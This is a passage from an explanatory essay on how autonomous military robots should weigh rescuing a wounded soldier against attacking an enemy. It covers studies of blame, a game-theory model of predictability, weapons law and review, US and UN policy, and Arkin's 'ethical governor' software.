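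The aim is for soldiers to trust the robot accurately, which may mean trusting it little. A soldier who correctly expects no help from the robot is better off than one who wrongly expects some. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), including researchers from the US Military Academy and the Army Research Laboratory, note in *Is It My looks?* that people trust a robot more accurately when they understand how it decides, and that this is harder when the robot can learn.

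### Who decided?

An officer who settles the choice before a mission has to answer for it afterwards. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the burden of a decision to use force must stay with the humans who make it, even when the decision was justified. If no one has decided beforehand what the robot should do about a casualty, the person most likely to be blamed is the nearest operator. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) warns that people who work with military AI can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. Others may stop feeling that the decisions are theirs.

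Some experimental evidence supports that last worry. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants made morally difficult decisions with input from either an aggressive or a conservative AI. The input influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either system. But an indirect measure of their sense of control rose, so we can't simply conclude that they had mentally handed over the decision.

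Outsiders assign blame in a distinct pattern, which Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz studied in *AI in the Sky* using a scenario based on the plot of a film. (Scheutz is the Tufts computer scientist with the robot carrying medicine.) In the scenario, a missile strike would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or a disembodied AI then decides to launch the missile or cancel the strike. In the first study, 720 people recruited online each read one version and judged the decision.

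Among people who read about the pilot, more thought it wrong to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%). Among those who read about the machines, more thought it wrong to launch (28%) than to cancel (20%). Blame followed the same pattern, although the effect was small. In two further studies, Malle and colleagues asked what the pilot, the drone or the AI *should* do. Support for launching was between 80% and 83% for all three, so people were not holding machines to a different standard of conduct.

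Malle and colleagues think the difference arises because people accept different excuses for pilots and drones. A pilot who launches can be excused because his commanders approved it, while one who cancels is going against them. People seem less ready to see a machine as part of the chain of command. The results of two changes to the story fit this explanation. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, though this drop just missed statistical significance. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer significant.

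If that is right, an order given beforehand tells the patrol what to expect and gives whoever follows it a justification that other people recognise. That justification extends to a robot's action only if people can see whose order it was carrying out, which is a reason to attach an officer's name to the setting.

Malle and colleagues excluded from their analysis anyone who rejected the idea that a machine can make moral decisions, which was 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of these people gave the machine little or no blame. If a drone or a robot leaves a soldier to die, perhaps half the public will look for a human to blame instead, and they will be angrier if there isn't one.

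Other experiments give different patterns, so nobody should base policy on a single experiment. In an earlier dilemma, where acting would sacrifice one person to save four, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. In the missile case, people blamed the human pilot more for holding back. Neither result applies easily to the wounded soldier, since rescuing him and attacking the enemy are both actions. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using cases from driving, medicine and the military, and found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, with no special treatment for machines. The more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

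This gives the army some reason to set a norm for the soldier-or-enemy choice. If the army has said that the robot helps the wounded first, everyone can see that a robot chasing an enemy instead has broken the rule, or that someone set it up wrongly. If the army has said nothing, people will judge the robot by their own norms. But a commander also has a motive to say nothing, because people may blame him less if they blame the robot more.

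People with military experience appear to want a human behind the decision, but the evidence is old. For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* in 2007, Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, who wanted a robot's ethics finished before the mission, surveyed 430 people online, of whom 127 reported military experience. Averaged over several roles, 87% of the military group accepted the use of a human soldier, 79% accepted a robot under a soldier's control, and 55% accepted an autonomous robot. Many did not accept the autonomous robot even though the question specified that it would operate under the same rules of engagement as a soldier. The respondents had volunteered for the survey, so the percentages don't show what armed forces as a whole think, or what officers think after several years of ground robots in Ukraine.

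Filler complicates the case for predictability by arguing that an army may also be at fault if it refuses to use AI where it could reasonably protect friendly forces or reduce civilian harm. If a predictable robot saves fewer soldiers than a less predictable one would, that is also the result of someone's choice.

### An enemy who knows the rule

An enemy who knows a robot's rules can use them to make it do what he wants. One of Hilliker's hypothetical cases concerns the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for enemy radar and flies into whatever is emitting it. An enemy who knew this could fix radar emitters to hospitals and school buses. In another hypothetical case, which Hilliker takes from a magazine article, insurgents provoke a robot into firing and have a volunteer jump in front of the gun, so that it seems to have killed a bystander. Hilliker also reports a real case in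 which insurgents captured an American bomb-disposal robot and turned it into a mobile bomb. An enemy who captures a robot may also be able to study its rules.

Game theory can be used to estimate how much planners lose by making the robot's soldier-or-enemy choice predictable. In a hypothetical encounter, the enemy either waits in ambush around the casualty or withdraws, and the robot either rescues or attacks. Each side chooses without seeing the other's move. The scores below are for the robot's side. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

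| | Enemy ambushes | Enemy withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Robot rescues | −4 | +2 |
| Robot attacks | +2 | −2 |

The worst result is a rescue attempt that meets an ambush, because both the robot and the soldier may be lost. If the enemy is leaving, the rescue succeeds. Attacking works well against an enemy who has stayed to spring an ambush, but chasing one who is leaving abandons the soldier for little gain.

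Suppose the army fixes a rule and the enemy learns it. If the robot always rescues, the enemy always ambushes, and the robot's side gets −4. If the robot always attacks, the enemy always withdraws, and the robot's side gets −2. With these scores, the best fixed rule is to attack every time, so an army that insisted on a single known rule would have a robot that never rescues anyone.

If the robot rescues with probability *p* and attacks otherwise, its side can expect −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 6*p*, against an ambush and 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2, against a withdrawal. The enemy will pick whichever is lower, so the robot's side does best when the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 0.4, where both are −0.4. Even an enemy who knows these odds cannot push the average below −0.4, because he has to move without knowing what the robot will do this time.

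Being predictable to this enemy loses the robot's side 1.6 points per encounter, the difference between −2 and −0.4. The side can recover some of that without getting the odds exactly right, because any probability of rescue above zero and below two-thirds does better than the best fixed rule. However, setting the probability too high does more harm than setting it too low, because robots that rescue too often drive into ambushes.

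The game simplifies real fighting. Its scores are made up, an enemy who wants to survive is not playing a zero-sum game, and few patrols in a firefight work out mixed strategies. But the game does show why the objection is serious. A side that follows a fixed rule can make a sensible choice in each single case and still lose steadily to an enemy who knows the rule.

### Secrecy, conditions and chance

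Planners could keep the rule secret, which can work very well against a careless enemy. If he assumes that robots rescue and always sets an ambush, a robot that secretly always attacks scores +2 each time. But a careful enemy who does not know the rule can ambush 40% of the time, and the robot's side can then expect no better than −0.4, whatever the robot does. Against him, secrecy gains nothing over randomising, and if there is a one-in-four chance that he has learned of the rule to attack, the expected score falls to −0.8. The enemy may guess a fixed rule after seeing only one encounter, because the robot makes the same choice every time. A rule kept secret from the enemy is also hard to teach to every private who might get shot, as the Israeli army found with the Hannibal Directive.

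A better reply is to make the choice depend on what the enemy is doing. Suppose the robot attacks if its software detects an ambush and rescues if it detects a withdrawal. With perfect detection, its side always gets +2. If the software is right with probability *r* in either case, the guaranteed score is 6*r* − 4. That is −0.4 at 60% accuracy, the same as randomising with the best possible odds, and +0.8 at 80%. Any detector that is right more than 60% of the time therefore does better than randomising, even if the rule is public.

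A conditional rule stops working if the enemy can fool the robot's detector. An enemy who knows the condition will try to hide the ambush, just as the imagined enemy of the Harpy puts emitters on school buses. If the robot then notices only one ambush in five, its score against an ambush drops to −2.8, which is worse than the score for attacking every time. The army therefore needs conditions that are difficult or expensive to fake.

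It also needs conditions that its own soldiers can see, so that they can predict what the robot will do. These two needs conflict. Everybody on the field can tell whether the enemy is shooting, but the enemy can choose to stop. A software estimate based on thermal images and patterns of movement is harder to fake, but a soldier lying in a ditch cannot work out what the estimate is.

Human soldiers already face a version of this problem. The TCCC sequence sends them to the casualty once effective fire has stopped, so an enemy can hold his fire until they arrive. The guidelines are public anyway, presumably because the value of having every soldier know them outweighs what an enemy can learn from them. The phrase "tactically feasible" also offers some protection, because it leaves the medic a judgement that an enemy cannot look up. Replacing it with numbers would remove that protection.

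The remaining option is for the robot to randomise, with odds that its own side knows. This carries no penalty in the game, but the game leaves out the rest of the patrol. Not knowing what the robot will do, the patrol may need spare stretcher-bearers, and its soldiers may cross each other's fire. If the patrol loses more than 1.6 points per encounter this way, the army would do better to fix the rule and let the enemy know it. Nobody has measured that loss, and in a small patrol it could easily exceed 1.6 points.

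The odds would also be difficult to justify to soldiers, even when the strategy is sound. Suppose the army decides that it has undervalued its wounded, and raises the score for a clean rescue from +2 to +6. Under the same equations, the best probability of rescue falls from 40% to about 29%, although one would expect it to rise. The enemy now has more to lose by withdrawing, so the robot's side has to make an ambush less attractive to him by rescuing less often.

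Trust would probably suffer in other ways. In the firefighting game, the message that restored trust gave a reason the player could accept, that someone else needed help first. A robot that leaves a casualty because of a random draw can give no reason that has anything to do with him. Soldiers would probably accept this no more readily than "I'm busy", but neither Webb and colleagues nor Kox and colleagues tested it. Soldiers also could not check the odds from experience. In 20 encounters, a robot with a 40% chance of rescuing would rescue eight casualties on average, but anything from four to twelve would be unremarkable, and a unit may not see 20 such encounters in a whole war.

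The officer who approved the 40% is still responsible for the policy, but nobody decided that this particular man should be left. An investigator would also need a record of the draw to tell whether the robot drew "attack" or failed to notice the casualty.

An army could avoid part of this by making the draw before the mission. Each morning a program would pick "rescue" or "attack" at the chosen odds and tell the patrol the result. The robot's choice would then be fully specified in advance. The soldiers would know exactly what it will do, the commander could plan around it, and the enemy would know only the odds. This fails if the enemy learns the day's result, from a prisoner or from watching an earlier encounter, because he can then choose his best response, and the average score on such days is −2.8. Even so, the daily draw beats an openly fixed rule as long as he finds out on fewer than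 two days in three. On an "attack" day, a wounded soldier would know to start crawling and his comrades would know to go and get him. If he died, the officer who had approved the odds would have to tell his family that the robot would have stopped for him on a "rescue" day.

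## What do law and policy require?

No treaty specifies which odds that officer should approve. The law of armed conflict governs how he may attack, and he can comply with most of it only if he knows roughly what an attack will do.

### What an attacker must foresee

The key words on predictability in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 are "expected" and "anticipated"; the treaty rules on attack rarely use the word "predictable" itself. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and other military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, he must hold back if the civilian harm he should expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. He must also take precautions, such as checking the target and choosing the means of attack likely to hurt the fewest civilians. A soldier does all this before he fires, but a commander who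 sends a robot to attack on its own has to do much of it before the robot leaves.

Suppose the enemy beyond the wounded soldier is firing from the doorway of a house where a family is sheltering. Stopping him would probably save the soldier, and several states count the safety of their own troops as military advantage. A minute later, he slings his rifle and turns to go. Shooting him would then gain much less but endanger the family just as much. The attack could be lawful at first and unlawful after he turns away, so the commander needs to know that the robot can distinguish the two situations, and how likely its bullets are to go through the wall.

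Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, doubts that commanders can make these judgements with software they do not understand. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he accepts that software may identify ordinary military targets more accurately than people do. Civilians who join the fighting are harder to identify, and a US naval handbook relies on a combatant's "honest determination" of the facts. A commander can hardly make that determination without knowing which facts the software used. On proportionality, Sullivan cites Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, but a programmer who gives every dead enemy the same score has made such a calculation.

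In one respect, these duties go further than Boer Deng's demand to know what the robot will do, because an attacker must also have a reasonable expectation of the outcome for civilians. That is closer to what the ICRC calls broad predictability. But if rescuing and attacking would both be lawful, the rules on attack don't require anyone to know which the robot will choose. Even a robot that chose at random could comply, as long as every attack it might make was lawful.

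The law is much less clear about how sure an attacker has to be. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of weapons that run on opaque AI, cites scholars who consider a weapon unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably. It also cites others who point out that no weapon has ever been accurate every time, and that one malfunction does not make a weapon illegitimate. Nobody has agreed on a number for "remote", and the study urges states to consider one. In 2007 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could expect to hit Zagreb but could not direct it at specific targets there.

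Lawyers also differ over whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain them. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may pass its tests by reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. If every enemy in the test scenes carried a large rucksack, a robot could score perfectly by attacking anyone with a rucksack, and then attack a medic carrying one. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but investigators can identify and understand those mistakes, which may be impossible with an AI process. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, in which case they may need to set thresholds for different uses.

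*Algorithmic fog of war* is stricter, concluding that AI with no interpretability at all is inconsistent with states' obligations. That seems too strong, since the rules on attack don't mention explanations, and gunners have long relied on firing tables that few of them could derive. But those tables hold almost everywhere because shells fly much the same way over any field, while a robot's test scores hold only for scenes like the ones in the test. When a commander faces a different scene, he has to rely on some understanding of how the robot chooses.

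### What a weapons reviewer would ask

Article 36 of the Protocol requires member states to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would break the law. The United States has not joined, and lawyers disagree about whether non-member states must formally review new weapons. The disagreement has limited effect because an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

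A reviewer usually starts from the circumstances in which the army means to use the weapon, and Boothby notes that the reviewer need not consider any others. For a robot that can rescue or attack, the reviewer would ask whether it will operate in open country or in inhabited streets, only by day or also at night, and how close to its own infantry. He would then check whether the tests match those conditions, since Boothby wants tests to reproduce the data and tasks that the system will meet in service. He would want to know how often the robot mistakes a wounded or surrendering enemy for one who is still fighting, and whether it stops firing when a man drops his weapon. He would also ask whether it reliably warns its operator of faults such as a hack or a corrupted program.

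The wounded soldier makes the scene harder for the robot to interpret because people gather around casualties. A medic may be kneeling over him, or neighbours may have come out with a door to use as a stretcher, and the robot must not attack any of them. A reviewer would learn little about how the robot would handle such a scene from firing-range tests with one target and one dummy on the ground.

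A weapons review should examine the robot's rescues, even though dragging a man to cover is not an attack. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that the same perception software may both steer a machine and recognise its targets. If the robot drives past casualties because it mistakes them for rubble, it may make similar errors when it uses its gun.

The reviewer can also approve the robot with conditions. He might allow it to rescue anywhere but to attack only where no civilians live. In a town, the robot would then have to choose rescue, so the legal condition would settle the choice between soldier and enemy without anyone ranking the two. Armies already confine some machines in a similar way. The study's example is the Guardium, an Israeli ground vehicle that the army used autonomously only along the well-mapped border with Gaza. In Boothby's view, a commander who stays within such limits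 is entitled to assume that the system is lawful. He needs new legal advice to use it in other circumstances or in another way.

### A robot that goes on learning

That rule works if the robot's behavior changes only when the army changes something. A robot that keeps adjusting its parameters in the field can start to behave differently even if the army uses it as planned.

Suppose a reviewer approves a robot in March. All summer, operators call it off pursuits to fetch the wounded, and it learns from their corrections. By September it goes to the casualty in situations where it used to attack. The patrol needs to know this, but if both choices were lawful in March, they are still lawful. If the same updates had also changed which people the robot classes as enemies, the legal problem would be much more serious. An officer who saw only that the robot was attacking less often could not tell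 whether its classification of enemies had changed.

The simplest solution is to freeze the robot's parameters before the review and require separate approval for every later update. An army could instead let the robot keep learning within an approved range, if engineers can confine it to that range. An army might accept that difficulty because, as *Algorithmic fog of war* explains, learning in the field helps a system adapt to the enemy. The study warns that it also makes the system less predictable.

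Frequent reviews also conflict with the wish to field weapons quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, which covers only weapons against drones, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If an army applied these rules to a learning robot, somebody would have to notice when its parameters had changed enough to matter. If the robot updated itself every week, a ten-day review would describe an old version by the time it was finished.

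### The American directive

The United States has its own rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced the original on 25 January 2023.

The Pentagon directive's best-known requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). This wording does not require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon news report by Jim Garamone, says that weapons also need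 extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before approval. People who use autonomous weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The tests are meant to prevent what the directive calls unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects that the operators "did not intend to be the targets". The listed causes include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This definition covers a robot that shoots a medic, but not the surprise that worried Deng. A robot that abandons a casualty and kills a lawful target may surprise the patrol, but it has hit what its operators meant it to hit. If it gives up a pursuit to fetch the casualty, that may also surprise the patrol, but it has used no force.

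Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Officials can also waive the directive, and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed by AGORA, addresses notice of these waivers.

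On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and requires a yearly review. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest guide to its rule. Yearly reviews could keep the rule current as the technology changes, but they might also make soldiers' knowledge of their robots go out of date more often.

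The memorandum defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but not predictability. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator could satisfy that by calling the robot back once it had set off after the enemy, but this could come too late for a casualty who may bleed to death in three minutes.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that officials also treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. If they did, updating the software that chooses between rescue and attack would count as changing a weapon, even if the robot's gun stayed the same.

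American policy is moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Its drafters envisaged "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and thought that the speed of future wars might require completely autonomous systems. They also wrote that AI-enhanced decisions call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which is close to Deng's demand, but they did not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, can imagine AI choosing targets one day. He told a conference covered by the Associated Press that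 people would first need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

### The ICRC and the treaty talks

The ICRC wants states to agree on a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons, bans those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated this call on 21 November 2026.

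The ban on targeting people would by itself settle most of Deng's case, because an enemy combatant is a person and no autonomous weapon could attack him. The robot could still rescue a soldier on its own, and a human operator could still use it to attack by remote control, but the robot would no longer choose between the two. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

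The ban on unpredictable weapons would need to define "unpredictable" carefully. According to Anews, the ICRC worries that people cannot easily predict or limit the *effects* of these weapons, which makes it harder to follow the rules that protect civilians. If the ban covered only unpredictable effects, a robot that tosses a coin between a lawful rescue and a lawful attack on a vehicle might be allowed. If it covered unpredictable *behaviour*, the same robot would be illegal, and so might one that always attacked but took a different route each time.

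States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the November 2026 Review Conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

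The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on the 21st without a binding treaty. Under a compromise, the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. News coverage focused on whether the rules would be binding and gave little of their wording, so it does not show whether the agreed elements require weapons to be predictable.

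About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct stricter limits. It also lists Ukraine, which has its own reasons to want capable robots, among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

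Governments can reasonably argue that existing law is enough, because it already applies to autonomous weapons and makes an attack with unforeseeable effects hard to justify. In 2023 the United States and several other countries adopted a non-binding declaration that military AI must comply with the law of armed conflict. The Congressional Research Service also records the argument that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

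Under existing law, each state judges its own weapons, often in secret and with no agreed figure for acceptable risk. Two states could test the same robot, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions, without the soldiers and civilians near it ever seeing either review. A treaty could give reviewers a common standard. It would do less to reduce secrecy unless it also required states to show their results to someone, and a treaty that needs every military power's consent may not include that requirement.

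### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over who should set limits on the military's use of the company's AI. Anthropic asked for contract terms that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon had adopted this "any lawful use" condition as a general policy for its AI vendors, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

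Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. Trump then tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and by late October it had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

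The government's position partly concerns predictability. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A platoon leader cannot plan around a robot if its supplier can switch it off or suddenly change how it treats casualties. The memorandum also keeps responsibility with commanders, who, unlike software companies, answer to elected leaders. Officials can enforce this view through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

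In Anthropic's favour, "any lawful use" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If nobody can foresee what a model would do in a weapon, attacking with that weapon may well be unlawful. But the Pentagon itself makes that judgement about weapons it wants, and it says little about its reviews. A contract that rules out fully autonomous weapons does not depend on the reviewers being right. It also would not have stopped anything the Pentagon admits to doing, since the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets. The revised doctrine suggests that planners want to keep the option of using fully autonomous weapons later.

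The lawsuit over the supply chain label cannot settle whether Claude, or any model like it, is fit to choose between saving a casualty and attacking an enemy. Whether a court upholds the label or strikes it down, the model might be a poor judge of who is wounded, and another company might sell the Pentagon one that is no better.

### Two robots, both lawful

Two armies could buy the same robot and set it differently, one to rescue whenever it can and the other to attack whenever it can. If the robot recognised its targets equally well and took equal care to spare civilians under both settings, both armies could approve it under Article 36, and the wording of Directive 3000.09 would not favour either setting. The rules on attack limit whom an army may shoot without ever obliging it to shoot anyone.

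The duty to take "all possible measures" to collect the wounded may seem to favour rescue. An army whose robots attack first would have to explain why rescue was not possible when a robot 20 metres away could have dragged the wounded soldier to cover. Its lawyers could cite enemy fire, but they would need a different answer if the enemy was already walking away. Whether an army puts rescue or attack first, it still has to program that priority and the conditions that would reverse it.

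## How can the choice be written as rules?

The best-known attempt to program such conditions is Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against written constraints and blocks the action if it violates any of them. Arkin proposed the work in 2006, and Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the Army, describes the goal as an artificial "conscience" that keeps a robot within the laws of war and its rules of engagement. He named the component after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds.

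### From a proposed shot to a fired one

The governor sits between the software that selects the robot's next action and the motors and weapons that carry it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as largely a "bolt-on component". It works in six steps:

1. The robot's control software proposes an action. If the action is lethal, such as dropping a bomb on a convoy, the governor holds it back for checking.
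2. The governor turns sensor readings, mission orders and outside intelligence into statements about the scene, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a hospital.
3. It compares these statements with its *prohibitions*, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an *obligation*, a rule of engagement that requires attacks on targets of this sort. If none applies, it blocks the attack.
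5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that keeps collateral damage acceptably low. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack has passed every check, the governor releases it. Otherwise the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the reason to the operator and to the robot's planning software.

Steps 3 and 4 come down to one line of logic. Let *F*₁ to *F*ₘ be the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the obligations, each of them true or false in the scene at hand. The robot may fire only if

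(not *F*₁ and not *F*₂ … and not *F*ₘ) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ … or *O*ₙ).

If any prohibition applies, the robot may not attack, however many obligations favour it. If none applies, a single obligation is enough, provided the software has identified the target with more certainty than a threshold set before the mission. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that robots would eventually be able to do this, but conceded that in most situations it was still beyond the state of the art. Any rule that depends on identifying the target can fail because of errors in perception.

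The law requires only that an attack be permissible, but the robot may fire only where an obligation applies. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that they required an obligation so that somebody would be answerable for every use of force. The obligations therefore list everything the robot may shoot at. Before a mission, the operator must read each one and tick its box, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type his name. Arkin's team tested this procedure only by having one experimenter play an untrained user, so the test showed that the screens worked, but not that soldiers understood what they were accepting.

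For step 5, the prototype rates each target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and looks up how much collateral damage that rating can justify.

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
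| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration, and levels 3 and 4 are identical. Germany would presumably object to any such table, given its view of abstract calculations. But an officer can read this one in half a minute and say which entry he disagrees with, which he can't do with a judgement in a pilot's head.

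The program starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one that does the least damage. If the table forbids even that much damage, the program moves on to a less effective weapon. In the invented figures for a small convoy, a guided bomb is 90% effective but endangers civilians out to 2,000 feet, while a missile is 20% effective and endangers them out to 20 feet. Because the program compares damage only between release positions for the same weapon, it takes the bomb whenever the table allows it, without checking whether the missile would have killed fewer bystanders.

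### The funeral and the convoy

The team tested the governor in a simulation of an unmanned aircraft looking for enemy forces in two permitted areas, or "kill zones". They set the aircraft's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first scenario, enemy fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the kill zones. The control software proposes an attack. The governor records the target as identified, inside the zone, and close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition is, in effect, "target identified and target near a cultural landmark". Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the attack without reaching the later steps. Arkin and colleagues based the scene on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

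In the second scenario, a convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and one obligation requires attacks on enemy convoys, so the governor searches for a position from which to release the bomb. It rejects one from which the bomb would damage the hospital, then finds one that spares both buildings and releases the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die.

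These runs show that the program worked as designed in two scenes that its designers had also created. They are weak evidence about a real battlefield, where the software would not be given a map with the hospital marked. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin's 2007 report, in which he calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The taxi example still shows what pre-specification involves, because whoever filled in the table had already accepted that "low" collateral damage could include the people in the taxi.

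### What the governor leaves open

Suppose the robot is on open ground with the wounded soldier and the enemy fighter. If its control software proposes driving to the soldier, the governor has nothing to check, because driving is not lethal. If the software proposes shooting the enemy, the governor checks the shot against its lists, but it never compares the shot with the rescue the robot could attempt instead. Any ranking of rescue against attack therefore has to be in the control software.

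Arkin's fuller reports support this reading. Arkin and colleagues have the governor evaluate "any lethal response". Under their algorithm, the robot continues its mission after most blocked attacks, but if the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces so that they can take him prisoner. The algorithm has no instruction for a wounded comrade.

The governor checks its obligations only after the control software has proposed an attack. An obligation can therefore permit an attack, but it can't start one or make the robot leave a casualty. The word "obligation" could suggest that attacking comes before everything else, as could Arkin and colleagues' statement that the rules of engagement determine where and when the robot "must exercise lethal force".

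The governor can still settle part of the choice indirectly. Suppose an army writes only one obligation, to engage any enemy who is firing on a friendly soldier. (Arkin and colleagues deny a robot any claim of self-defence, but leave open that it may defend soldiers under attack.) The robot may then fire if the enemy is shooting at the casualty, but if he is retreating with his rifle slung, no obligation applies and the governor blocks the shot. Human soldiers following TCCC behave in much the same way unless they have separate orders to pursue. But blocking the shot does not send the robot to the casualty. Unless somebody has also programmed a rescue, the robot may sit still or drive past him on its way to the next checkpoint.

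The operator's override also controls only whether the robot fires, and does nothing to get the soldier to cover. In the design by Arkin and colleagues, the operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction. He can stop a permitted shot alone and at once, but firing a forbidden one takes two authorised people, and the system reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. The design combines the governor's setting and the override with an "exclusive or", so the override flips whatever the governor has decided. If an operator signalled the robot to stop just after the governor had withdrawn permission, the signal would therefore count as a command to fire, and only the two-person requirement would prevent the shot.

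### Whose safety comes first

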